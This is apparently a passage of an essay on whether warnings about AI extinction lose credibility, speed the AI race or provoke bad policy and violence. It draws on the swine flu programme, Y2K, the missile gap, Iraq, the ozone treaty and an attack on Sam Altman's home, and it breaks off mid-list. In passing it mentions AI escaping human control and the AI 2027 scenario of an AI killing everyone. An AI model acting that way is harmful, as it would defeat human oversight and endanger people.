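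Telling the students the probability of frost increased compliance more than reducing false alarms did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports a similar result from a 100-round game in which players could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss. Each round, some players received a flat recommendation and others a probability. Flat recommendations worked better when the advice was to carry on with what made sense anyway, while probabilities worked better when the advice was to change course. Bolton and Katok think this is because a flat recommendation sounds certain, so players lose faith in it when it proves wrong. Giving players both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each.

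Numbers also worked better in a more complicated task. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022), 489 students saw 40 simulated storms, each with seven successive forecasts. Students who saw a percentage chance of a tornado understood the forecasts best, trusted them most and made the best decisions. Students trusted colour codes least, and tended to confuse the likelihood of a tornado with its severity.

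The players in these experiments got quick feedback over repeated rounds, which nobody can get about extinction. But the results suggest that after a decade without catastrophe, a warning like Hubinger's, which put the risk at over 10 per cent within the next decade, would keep more trust than a flat statement that AI will kill everyone.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. The experts who advised the government later said they had thought the chance of an epidemic was between 2 and 20 per cent. But David Mathews, the secretary of health, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In March President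 Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

About 45 million people, roughly one American in five, had the vaccine that autumn. The epidemic never came, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all, and about 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The government halted the programme in December.

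Some precaution was reasonable. Even a 2 per cent chance of a million deaths amounts to 20,000 expected deaths, though that figure assumes a virus as deadly as the 1918 one and ignores the antibiotics developed since. The government could also have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread, as the polio researcher Albert Sabin later recommended. The worst fault in the warning itself was that Mathews presented a possibility as a prediction. If the true chance was between 2 and 20 per cent, a pandemic was unlikely.

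The effect of the 1976 swine flu affair on later trust is unclear. It embarrassed the government's disease-control agency, and the agency's director lost his job over it. But the proportion of Americans over 65 who had a yearly flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to about two thirds ten years later, so older people at least had not turned against flu vaccines permanently. When a different swine flu caused a pandemic in 2009, only about a quarter of Americans were vaccinated against it. Memories of 1976 could explain that, but so could late supplies and the mildness of most cases.

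### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that banks, power grids and nuclear early-warning systems would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and only scattered faults occurred. Pinker considers this a false alarm, but many of the programmers say their repairs prevented the failures.

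The Y2K bug was real, since an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Some errors also went unfixed. One caused a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on old custom-built programs and could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. This comparison is the best evidence available, and it suggests that the repairs prevented a lot of damage but that the worst predictions were never likely to come true. Some organisations could probably have waited to fix programs until they broke.

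Tornado forecasters can count their false alarms because people's actions do not affect whether a tornado comes. If a danger is preventable, people who heed a warning may prevent the disaster, and the outcome is then the same as if there had never been any danger. A warner who helped prevent a disaster may therefore get no credit, while one who was wrong can claim to have prevented one.

The same dispute could follow any law on AI. Suppose governments pass strict rules in 2027 and the next ten years go well. Advocates of alarm will say the rules worked, and critics will say they were never necessary. As with the date bug, evidence could come from places that took no precautions and from tests that reproduce the fault on a small scale. Both methods would be harder to use for a superintelligent AI, because one careless country could endanger all the others and nobody can safely build such a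 system to see whether it fails.

### GPT-2 and the search for failed predictions

People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to the usual story, the company called it too dangerous to release, and it turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI's own statement was narrower. It withheld the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, such as generating misleading news, impersonating people online and automating spam, and published a much smaller version. It described the decision as an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released larger versions in stages over the following months and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have overestimated what spammers would do with GPT-2, but it made no claim about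 extinction, so the episode is better evidence of how headlines exaggerate cautious statements.

People who worry about AI have argued over the broader charge. At a conference in late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer who shares the advocates' fears then asked on social media for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. No reply gave one. However, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views, so it was not a strong test of whether such predictions exist.

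It did turn up some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society recommended strict controls on AI models above a level of computing power that some released models had already passed. The writer counted this as a mistake that makes advocates look foolish, but not as a failed prediction, because someone who asks for a precaution doesn't claim that disaster is certain without it. That distinction is correct, but people who hear that a kind of model needs strict controls, and then use one without harm, may not make it.

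Another problem is that some warnings are hard to test. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly accuse him of crying wolf before 2043, but sceptics also have to wait until then to check his forecast. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates. Giving no date avoids the loss of credibility that may follow when an early date passes, but it also gives people little reason to believe the forecaster in the first place. The writer did accept a deadline for the movement as a whole, agreeing that it will be fair to say advocates cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at the most.

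### Attention that comes too early

In 2023 prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies signed statements about the risk of extinction from AI, and politicians began to repeat their warnings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that the warnings had gained attention too soon. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. He suggested that by 2028 people might see the excitement of 2023 as slightly silly, and that politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be reluctant to do so again, possibly just as the danger was becoming acute.

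He did not think raising awareness had been wrong, since governments might need decades to prepare. He wanted advocates to say clearly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and that it could take much longer than ten years. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers might well appear to have been right.

One reader objected that even if the most dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years away, AI would keep doing impressive things until then, so the earlier warnings would not look foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought people would instead enjoy the benefits of impressive and useful machines, see no catastrophe, and conclude that the warnings had nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

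So far the first reader looks closer to the truth. In YouGov's polls, neither American liberals nor conservatives became noticeably calmer about AI over three years without a catastrophe. But AI also improved rapidly in those years, and many people took the attack on Hugging Face as a near miss. The polls can't show what would happen after a decade in which AI improved slowly and caused no such incidents.

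### The authors' grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. In early 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress, where it could be measured, had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario ran at the same reduced pace, the extermination of humanity would move from mid-2030 to about 2033.

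This miss counts against the scenario's timing. It is little evidence against the claim that a superintelligent AI would want to kill people, which nothing that happened in 2025 could have tested. Progress at two thirds of the scenario's extraordinary pace is also faster than many sceptics expected. The forecasters deserve some credit for checking their own predictions, which few other forecasters or their critics do.

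The title makes the forecast look more definite than it was, since 2027 was only the year the authors thought most likely. As Pinker notes, Alexander has not put a date on his own odds of extinction either. But many people will know only the title, and they may well decide on 1 January 2028 that the forecast failed.

### What a quiet decade should change

Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent per decade or 1 per cent per decade. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. If the higher figure is right, the chance of such a quiet decade was 80 per cent, and if the lower one is right, it was 99 per cent. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the higher figure should now be

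0.5 × 0.80 ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 1 per cent per decade. After a decade without a catastrophe, she should give the higher figure a probability of about 45 per cent, and her overall estimate of the risk in the next decade should fall from 10.5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. It would take more than a century without a catastrophe to bring the probability she gives the higher figure below 10 per cent.

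A decade without a catastrophe reduces the credibility of a confident warning far more than that of a less confident one. In each row below, a listener starts out thinking that the warning's estimate and a risk of 1 per cent are equally likely to be correct.

| Risk of catastrophe claimed for the decade | Chance of a quiet decade if the claim is right | Belief in the claim after a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|
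| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 20% | 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

In the online argument about crying wolf, one participant put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent and said he would accept the loss of reputation if humanity survived, since outcomes with a one-in-ten chance are not that rare. He is right that survival wouldn't prove him wrong, but a listener who had given his estimate even odds of being right should afterwards give it about one chance in eleven.

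The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every decade and that people learn only whether a catastrophe happened. If the danger begins only when someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody does for ten years, then people who expected one sooner were wrong about the timing, but we have learned very little about the danger. The behaviour of AI systems in safety tests might also change a reasonable person's belief much more than the absence of a catastrophe does.

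Good behaviour by AI may be less reassuring than it looks, though. In the passages of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and raises the stock market to 20 times its present level before it kills everyone. Since the scenario includes a prosperous decade, such a decade can't count as evidence against it. Critics can reasonably reply that a theory compatible with perfect behaviour needs strong evidence of some other kind.

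Many listeners instead tend to judge a forecast right or wrong by whether the event happens, as did the students who gave up on good advice after three nights. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a justified warning that happened not to come true, but 35 per cent described one that had no good reason behind it. Someone in the second group may see a warning of a 20 per cent risk as discredited if the event does not happen, even though the speaker thought that was the most likely outcome.

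Openness may limit the loss of trust. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), transparent agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. For AI, this would mean stating at the outset how likely a catastrophe is, over what period, and what would show the warning to be wrong. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, that won't refute the claim, but many people who read it will think it does.

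## Whether alarm speeds the race or provokes bad policy

People who believe a warning can still respond to it badly, for example by rushing to build the thing they fear. The earlier break-even calculation shows that alarm can do net harm even if it is less likely to backfire than to succeed. Some critics think it backfired years ago, when several people who had heard that superintelligence might destroy humanity founded companies to build it.

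Sam Altman has said much the same. He tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a person can. He also said Yudkowsky had helped the British company DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing him, since Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like Altman's of leading humanity to its death. But documents from the time support part of the claim.

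### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg has called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century", according to *What is superintelligence?* (2016). Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel, where Hassabis met Thiel, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. Business Insider reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing for a meeting with Thiel and won him over by talking about chess, so fear does not seem to have been what persuaded Thiel to invest.

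Jaan Tallinn, who has long worried about AI risk, also invested in DeepMind, and people sometimes call him a founding investor. In a comment preserved in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he says his fund missed the first round, joined two later ones and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. So people worried about AI gave DeepMind an introduction and some early money. In 2014 Google bought the company for a reported $400 million to $600 million, at least 170 times what Thiel had invested. DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

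The warnings mattered more to OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

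A few months later, on 25 May, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit. In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

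The warnings had persuaded Altman that AI was dangerous, but he didn't believe anyone could stop it. That belief, together with his distrust of Google, led him to start a laboratory rather than urge caution. If he had thought a ban possible, the same fear might have led him to campaign for one. He had been planning a public letter about regulating AI, but in June he suggested holding it back until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

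Musk's emails are more anxious. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that they had to hire the best people or lose to it. He thought DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind built no such thing in that time, but the fear of it helped to justify higher salaries and greater urgency at OpenAI.

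The founders also received warnings about their own plan. Days after they announced OpenAI, Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. In it he imagined the plans for a cheap home-made nuclear bomb reaching every household in the world. Someone sent Musk the post in January 2016 and told him that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that sharing everything was the right way to attract recruits for now, but that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its best models, though it also had commercial reasons to do so.

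When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). He also testified that OpenAI exists because the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. According to Fortune (2023), however, the founders made OpenAI a non-profit because they feared that Google would turn its lead into a monopoly. The emails contain both fears, and they are better evidence than testimony because nobody writing them had a lawsuit to win. The jury left the matter unsettled, ruling only that Musk had sued too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

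Anthropic followed in 2021, founded by Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. Tallinn led their first funding round, of $124 million, so in this case someone who feared extinction from AI did help fund a new competitor. Anthropic says it finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded. Coxon says people at Anthropic race because they trust nobody else to be careful, and Altman told Musk something similar in 2015.

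### Would the race have started without the warnings?

In a 2023 post, Alexander wrote that people who worried about AI in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race, and that Musk destroyed this plan by founding OpenAI. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected, pointing out that the chip maker Nvidia, the big technology companies and the universities had never been part of any such plan. Another doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than 12 months. He gave no evidence for that figure, but the emails offer some support for the general idea.

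In February 2016 Greg Brockman, who was recruiting for OpenAI, listed what its rivals were offering. Facebook was paying one engineer $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. Google was paying a third $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. The organisations that studied the danger had very little money by comparison. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's institute at Oxford at about $1 million each, less than Facebook had offered one researcher. Musk's gift of $10 million for research on AI risk, which *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions, was small by the industry's standards, though large for that field.

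The large companies were therefore competing for AI researchers before OpenAI had achieved anything. OpenAI soon needed much more money than frightened donors could provide. Altman testified that becoming a profit-making business was the only way to raise it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI gives a similar explanation for changing its structure. The investors who put in billions of dollars mostly hoped for a return.

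Still, a small group can change the timing of a race that large companies fund. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier than most of its rivals and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to offer it to the public. It hurried to do so after ChatGPT succeeded. This suggests that OpenAI brought the commercial race forward by more than it did the technology.

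Records from inside Google, Meta and Microsoft could give a better answer. If the companies had already approved large budgets for language models before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI probably made a difference of months. If executives multiplied those budgets in response to ChatGPT, with no earlier plan to do so, the difference could be years. Researchers would also have to find out where OpenAI's first employees would otherwise have worked, and how much of their work rivals would soon have done anyway.

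Even a speed-up of several years would be weak evidence against warning the public. The founders of these companies were a few well-connected technologists who had read or heard arguments about superintelligence, and ordinary voters who hear the same arguments cannot start a laboratory. The history better supports Karnofsky's habit of choosing his words to avoid exciting people who might join the race. But a campaign aimed at voters will also reach investors and generals, and its organizers cannot control which of them act on it.

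### The missile gap

Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

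By September 1961 the agencies had spy satellite photographs and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been about four, and the United States had several times as many.

The analysts thought a large Soviet force was quite likely, not a remote possibility, because they knew what Soviet factories could build and had almost no evidence of what the factories were building. Better photographs corrected the mistake, but too late to change the politics. The Kennedy administration still expanded the American force, and its successor completed the deployment of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defence under both presidents, conceded in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own forces in turn.

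Pinker exaggerates when he says the imaginary missile gap set off the arms race, since both countries were already developing missiles. He could fairly say that it enlarged the race. The Americans responded in a way that threatened the Soviet Union, which then had reason to do the same.

A warning about AI could have this effect if people took it to mean that another country was about to win. Smith says the main objection to slowing AI down is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones, and he thinks the American lead is very small. Underestimating that lead may cause the United States to refuse a slowdown that would be safe, while overestimating it could lead to a one-sided slowdown that puts China ahead. Better information about Chinese AI would therefore be very useful, as the satellite photographs would have been in 1958. A warning that nobody can control a superintelligence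 gives a government much less reason to hurry, because winning would do it no good.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Suskind argues that the same attitude shaped the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003.

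Expected-value reasoning does not support that rule. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden weapon exists, and that it will kill 500,000 people if it does. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths, so a war that kills 100,000 people to remove the danger kills 20 times as many as it can be expected to save. Somebody who treats the 1 per cent as a certainty counts all 500,000 deaths and will approve the war. An advocate of alarm makes a smaller version of Cheney's mistake if she puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and then weighs every remedy as if extinction were certain.

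The intelligence about Iraq was also wrong. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons. More inspections would have done very little harm compared with the war, which killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

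So officials misread the evidence and also chose a drastic remedy when they could have learned more first. Public fear made that choice easier. Pinker quotes President Bush's warning that final proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". Voters could do little to check the claim, and their government was offering war as the remedy. Frightened voters might just as easily support an AI safety law or a crash programme to beat China, depending on which their leaders propose.

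### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols from 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still collecting some of the strongest evidence that CFCs were to blame.

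The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened it to a nearly complete phase-out as the evidence grew stronger and manufacturers developed substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Scientists who advise the UN expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

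The ozone case shows that frightening warnings about the whole planet can lead to good law. People acted before they were certain, and they would have been wrong to wait. But the ozone problem was much easier to solve than the problem of AI. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, a few companies made most of the CFCs, and buyers could get a refrigerator that worked nearly as well without them. Cheating would have gained a country some cheap refrigerant, whereas a country that cheats on an AI agreement may expect great wealth or a military advantage, and its rivals will fear that it has cheated.

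The treaty's design may still be a useful model. Its first limits were modest, governments reviewed them at regular intervals, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. An AI treaty could begin with inspections and incident reports, and limit development only if test results worsened. Governments could relax such a treaty if the danger proved smaller than expected, whereas nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq. Three famous cases cannot show how often alarm backfires, but in all of them the result depended heavily on the remedy governments chose.

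### What followed the warnings of 2026

People who credit alarm with the political changes of 2026 have to separate the effects of Coxon's warning from those of the break-in at Hugging Face, which the public learned about in July. The order of events rules out some explanations for the changes.

| Response | Date | After the break-in became public? | After Coxon's resignation? |
|---|---|---|---|
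| California's law on frontier AI | September 2025 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | No | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders's draft ban | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Neither event can have caused the state laws. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Earlier warnings probably did contribute to these laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature drew on their report when it wrote the 2025 law.

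In 2023, Hinton and hundreds of other scientists warned of extinction without any incident like the break-in. That year, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. So warnings can produce policy without an incident. But Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, which suggests that support for it was neither broad nor deep.

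The employees' letter came out after the break-in became public but does not mention it. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on self-improving AI from the month before, so it had at least one motive that predated the break-in. The break-in did change some people's minds. Mowshowitz writes that he would previously have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterwards thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models.

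By one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. But they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Warnings about AI had helped to bring some of the signatories into the field. OpenAI now officially expected that the world would at some point need to control the pace of AI development, eleven years after Altman had told Musk that nobody could stop AI.

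Amodei published his call for a coordinated slowdown in the week of Coxon's resignation, but did not give the resignation as a reason. It may still have affected when he published the call or how many people read it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei, and some companies were reportedly holding secret talks on how to slow down together. Smith takes this as proof that their fear is sincere, because a slowdown would let smaller rivals catch up. That would be true if only the leading companies slowed down, voluntarily. But an agreement the government enforced on everybody might protect the leaders' position, so their support for one is weaker evidence of sincerity than Smith thinks.

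The White House accord does not require anyone to slow down. Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, although Smith had heard rumours that some of the president's advisers wanted Trump to act. In late November, Sanders and Representative Ansari were still calling for restrictions that Congress had not passed.

The break-in and the warnings probably would not have had the same effect separately. If nobody had warned about AI escaping human control, many people might have taken the break-in for an ordinary security failure. Without the break-in, Coxon would have been one more employee who resigned over fears about the future. Measuring how much alarm adds would require a serious incident that prompted little public warning, or a warning as prominent as Coxon's that followed no incident. Hinton's resignation in 2023 is the nearest example of a warning without an incident, and the federal policy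 from that year did not last.

These responses give no evidence that alarm made American companies go faster in 2026. Their leaders publicly endorsed slowing down, and they had no obvious reason to do so if the warnings had only excited investors. But a public endorsement commits a company to little, and a company could support a slowdown while hurrying to finish its next model before the limits take effect.

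### The technopanic charge

Some critics of alarm worry more about the laws it might produce than about a faster race. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to rhetoric designed to terrify people, which they think pushes politicians towards strict rules that delay or prevent useful inventions.

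They blame the news media for part of this. Once newspapers noticed the story in 2023, they competed to write the most exaggerated headlines, and the cover of *Time* that June read "THE END OF HUMANITY". They also quote proposals that most people would consider extreme. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor, called for an indefinite ban on AI across many industries.

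Fear of a technology can lead to harmful policy. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and planned to close the rest. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths attracted far less attention than the accident had. Laws that slowed medical uses of AI could do similar harm, and the people who died would not know that a treatment might have existed.

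Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, including religious language about godlike machines, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. The last sign is a fair test of any proposal. The others are weak evidence of whether a warning is correct, because people can describe a real danger in religious or cinematic terms. An intense reaction is a panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger, so critics who use the word have to show that the danger is small.

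The laws passed so far also give little support to the charge that alarm provokes bad policy. More than three years after *Time*'s cover, SB 1047 had been vetoed and Biden's order revoked. Neither of the two main state laws bans a model or stops a hospital from using one. These rules impose costs, particularly if every state writes its own, but they are much milder than Weiss-Blatt and colleagues feared.

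Sanders's bill is a better example of what they had in mind. It would threaten researchers with prison for work on a kind of AI that is hard to define, and a vague definition could discourage harmless research. A supporter can answer that a ban on superintelligence need not affect the narrower systems that help diagnose cancer or design drugs. That depends on how the law is worded, and legislators who write it in the weeks after a frightening incident may not take the time to word it carefully.

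## Whether alarm leads to violence

Some critics of alarm worry less about hasty laws than about a frightened person turning violent. Their main example is the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned.

### The attack and the court case

On Friday 10 April, a Molotov cocktail briefly set fire to a gate outside Altman's house in San Francisco but injured no one, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to kill anyone inside.

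The federal complaint alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Police allegedly found him with a document called "Your Last Warning", in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard, 1News (2026) reports. Officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

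Moreno-Gama warned of "impending extinction" in his writings, according to court filings reported in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) recounts that before the attack, Moreno-Gama told reporters from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. He had also joined a public Discord group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and posted about 30 messages there. Shapira, a PauseAI member, recalled that in some of them Moreno-Gama said there was not much anyone could do and that he might take matters into his own hands. Other members told him firmly that this was not what they did. Shapira said he was unsure of the exact words.

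His public defender, Diamond Ward, gives a different account. She says that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that he acted in a mental health crisis, without any desire to harm. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes her as calling the case "a property crime at best". The acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person with a severe mental illness can still make plans.

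On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyers were not seeking diversion for now. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In late October, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty to both the federal and state charges.

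*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf about a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, but the call is weak evidence of a plot.

Shapira also mentioned a report that somebody had fired a gun at or near Altman's house soon after the first attack, and he took it for an imitation. He did not know how much reporting there had been, and the shots may have had nothing to do with AI. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), McCabe (2026) examined two attacks from that April. They were the first attack and one in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots at the door of a city councillor who supported a new data centre. McCabe did not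 include the reported shooting near Altman's house.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's *Time* article

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed rhetoric about AI for the attack. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the violence. In a blog post, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* may have contributed, but he also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

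Much of the argument concerned the March 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on illegal data centres. The worldwide ban he wanted made no exception for governments or armies, and he also called for tracking all advanced AI chips sold. The investor Marc Andreessen and others took the passage about airstrikes as proof that the movement was violent. Shapira answers that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that a treaty nobody will enforce is useless.

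Shapira is right about the main point. Yudkowsky addressed governments, and someone who wants the police to arrest burglars is not asking her neighbours to shoot them. But his proposal goes further than treaty enforcement usually does. He applies the threat to countries that never signed the agreement, and he says that preventing extinction by AI should take priority even over preventing a full nuclear war. A reader who accepts that ranking could wonder why a much smaller act of violence should be ruled out. Yudkowsky doesn't tell individuals to attack anyone, but an unstable reader could conclude from the article that the stakes outweigh everything else.

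### From high stakes to violence

Critics think the danger lies in the reasoning itself, whatever the movement's leaders say about violence. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops its development.
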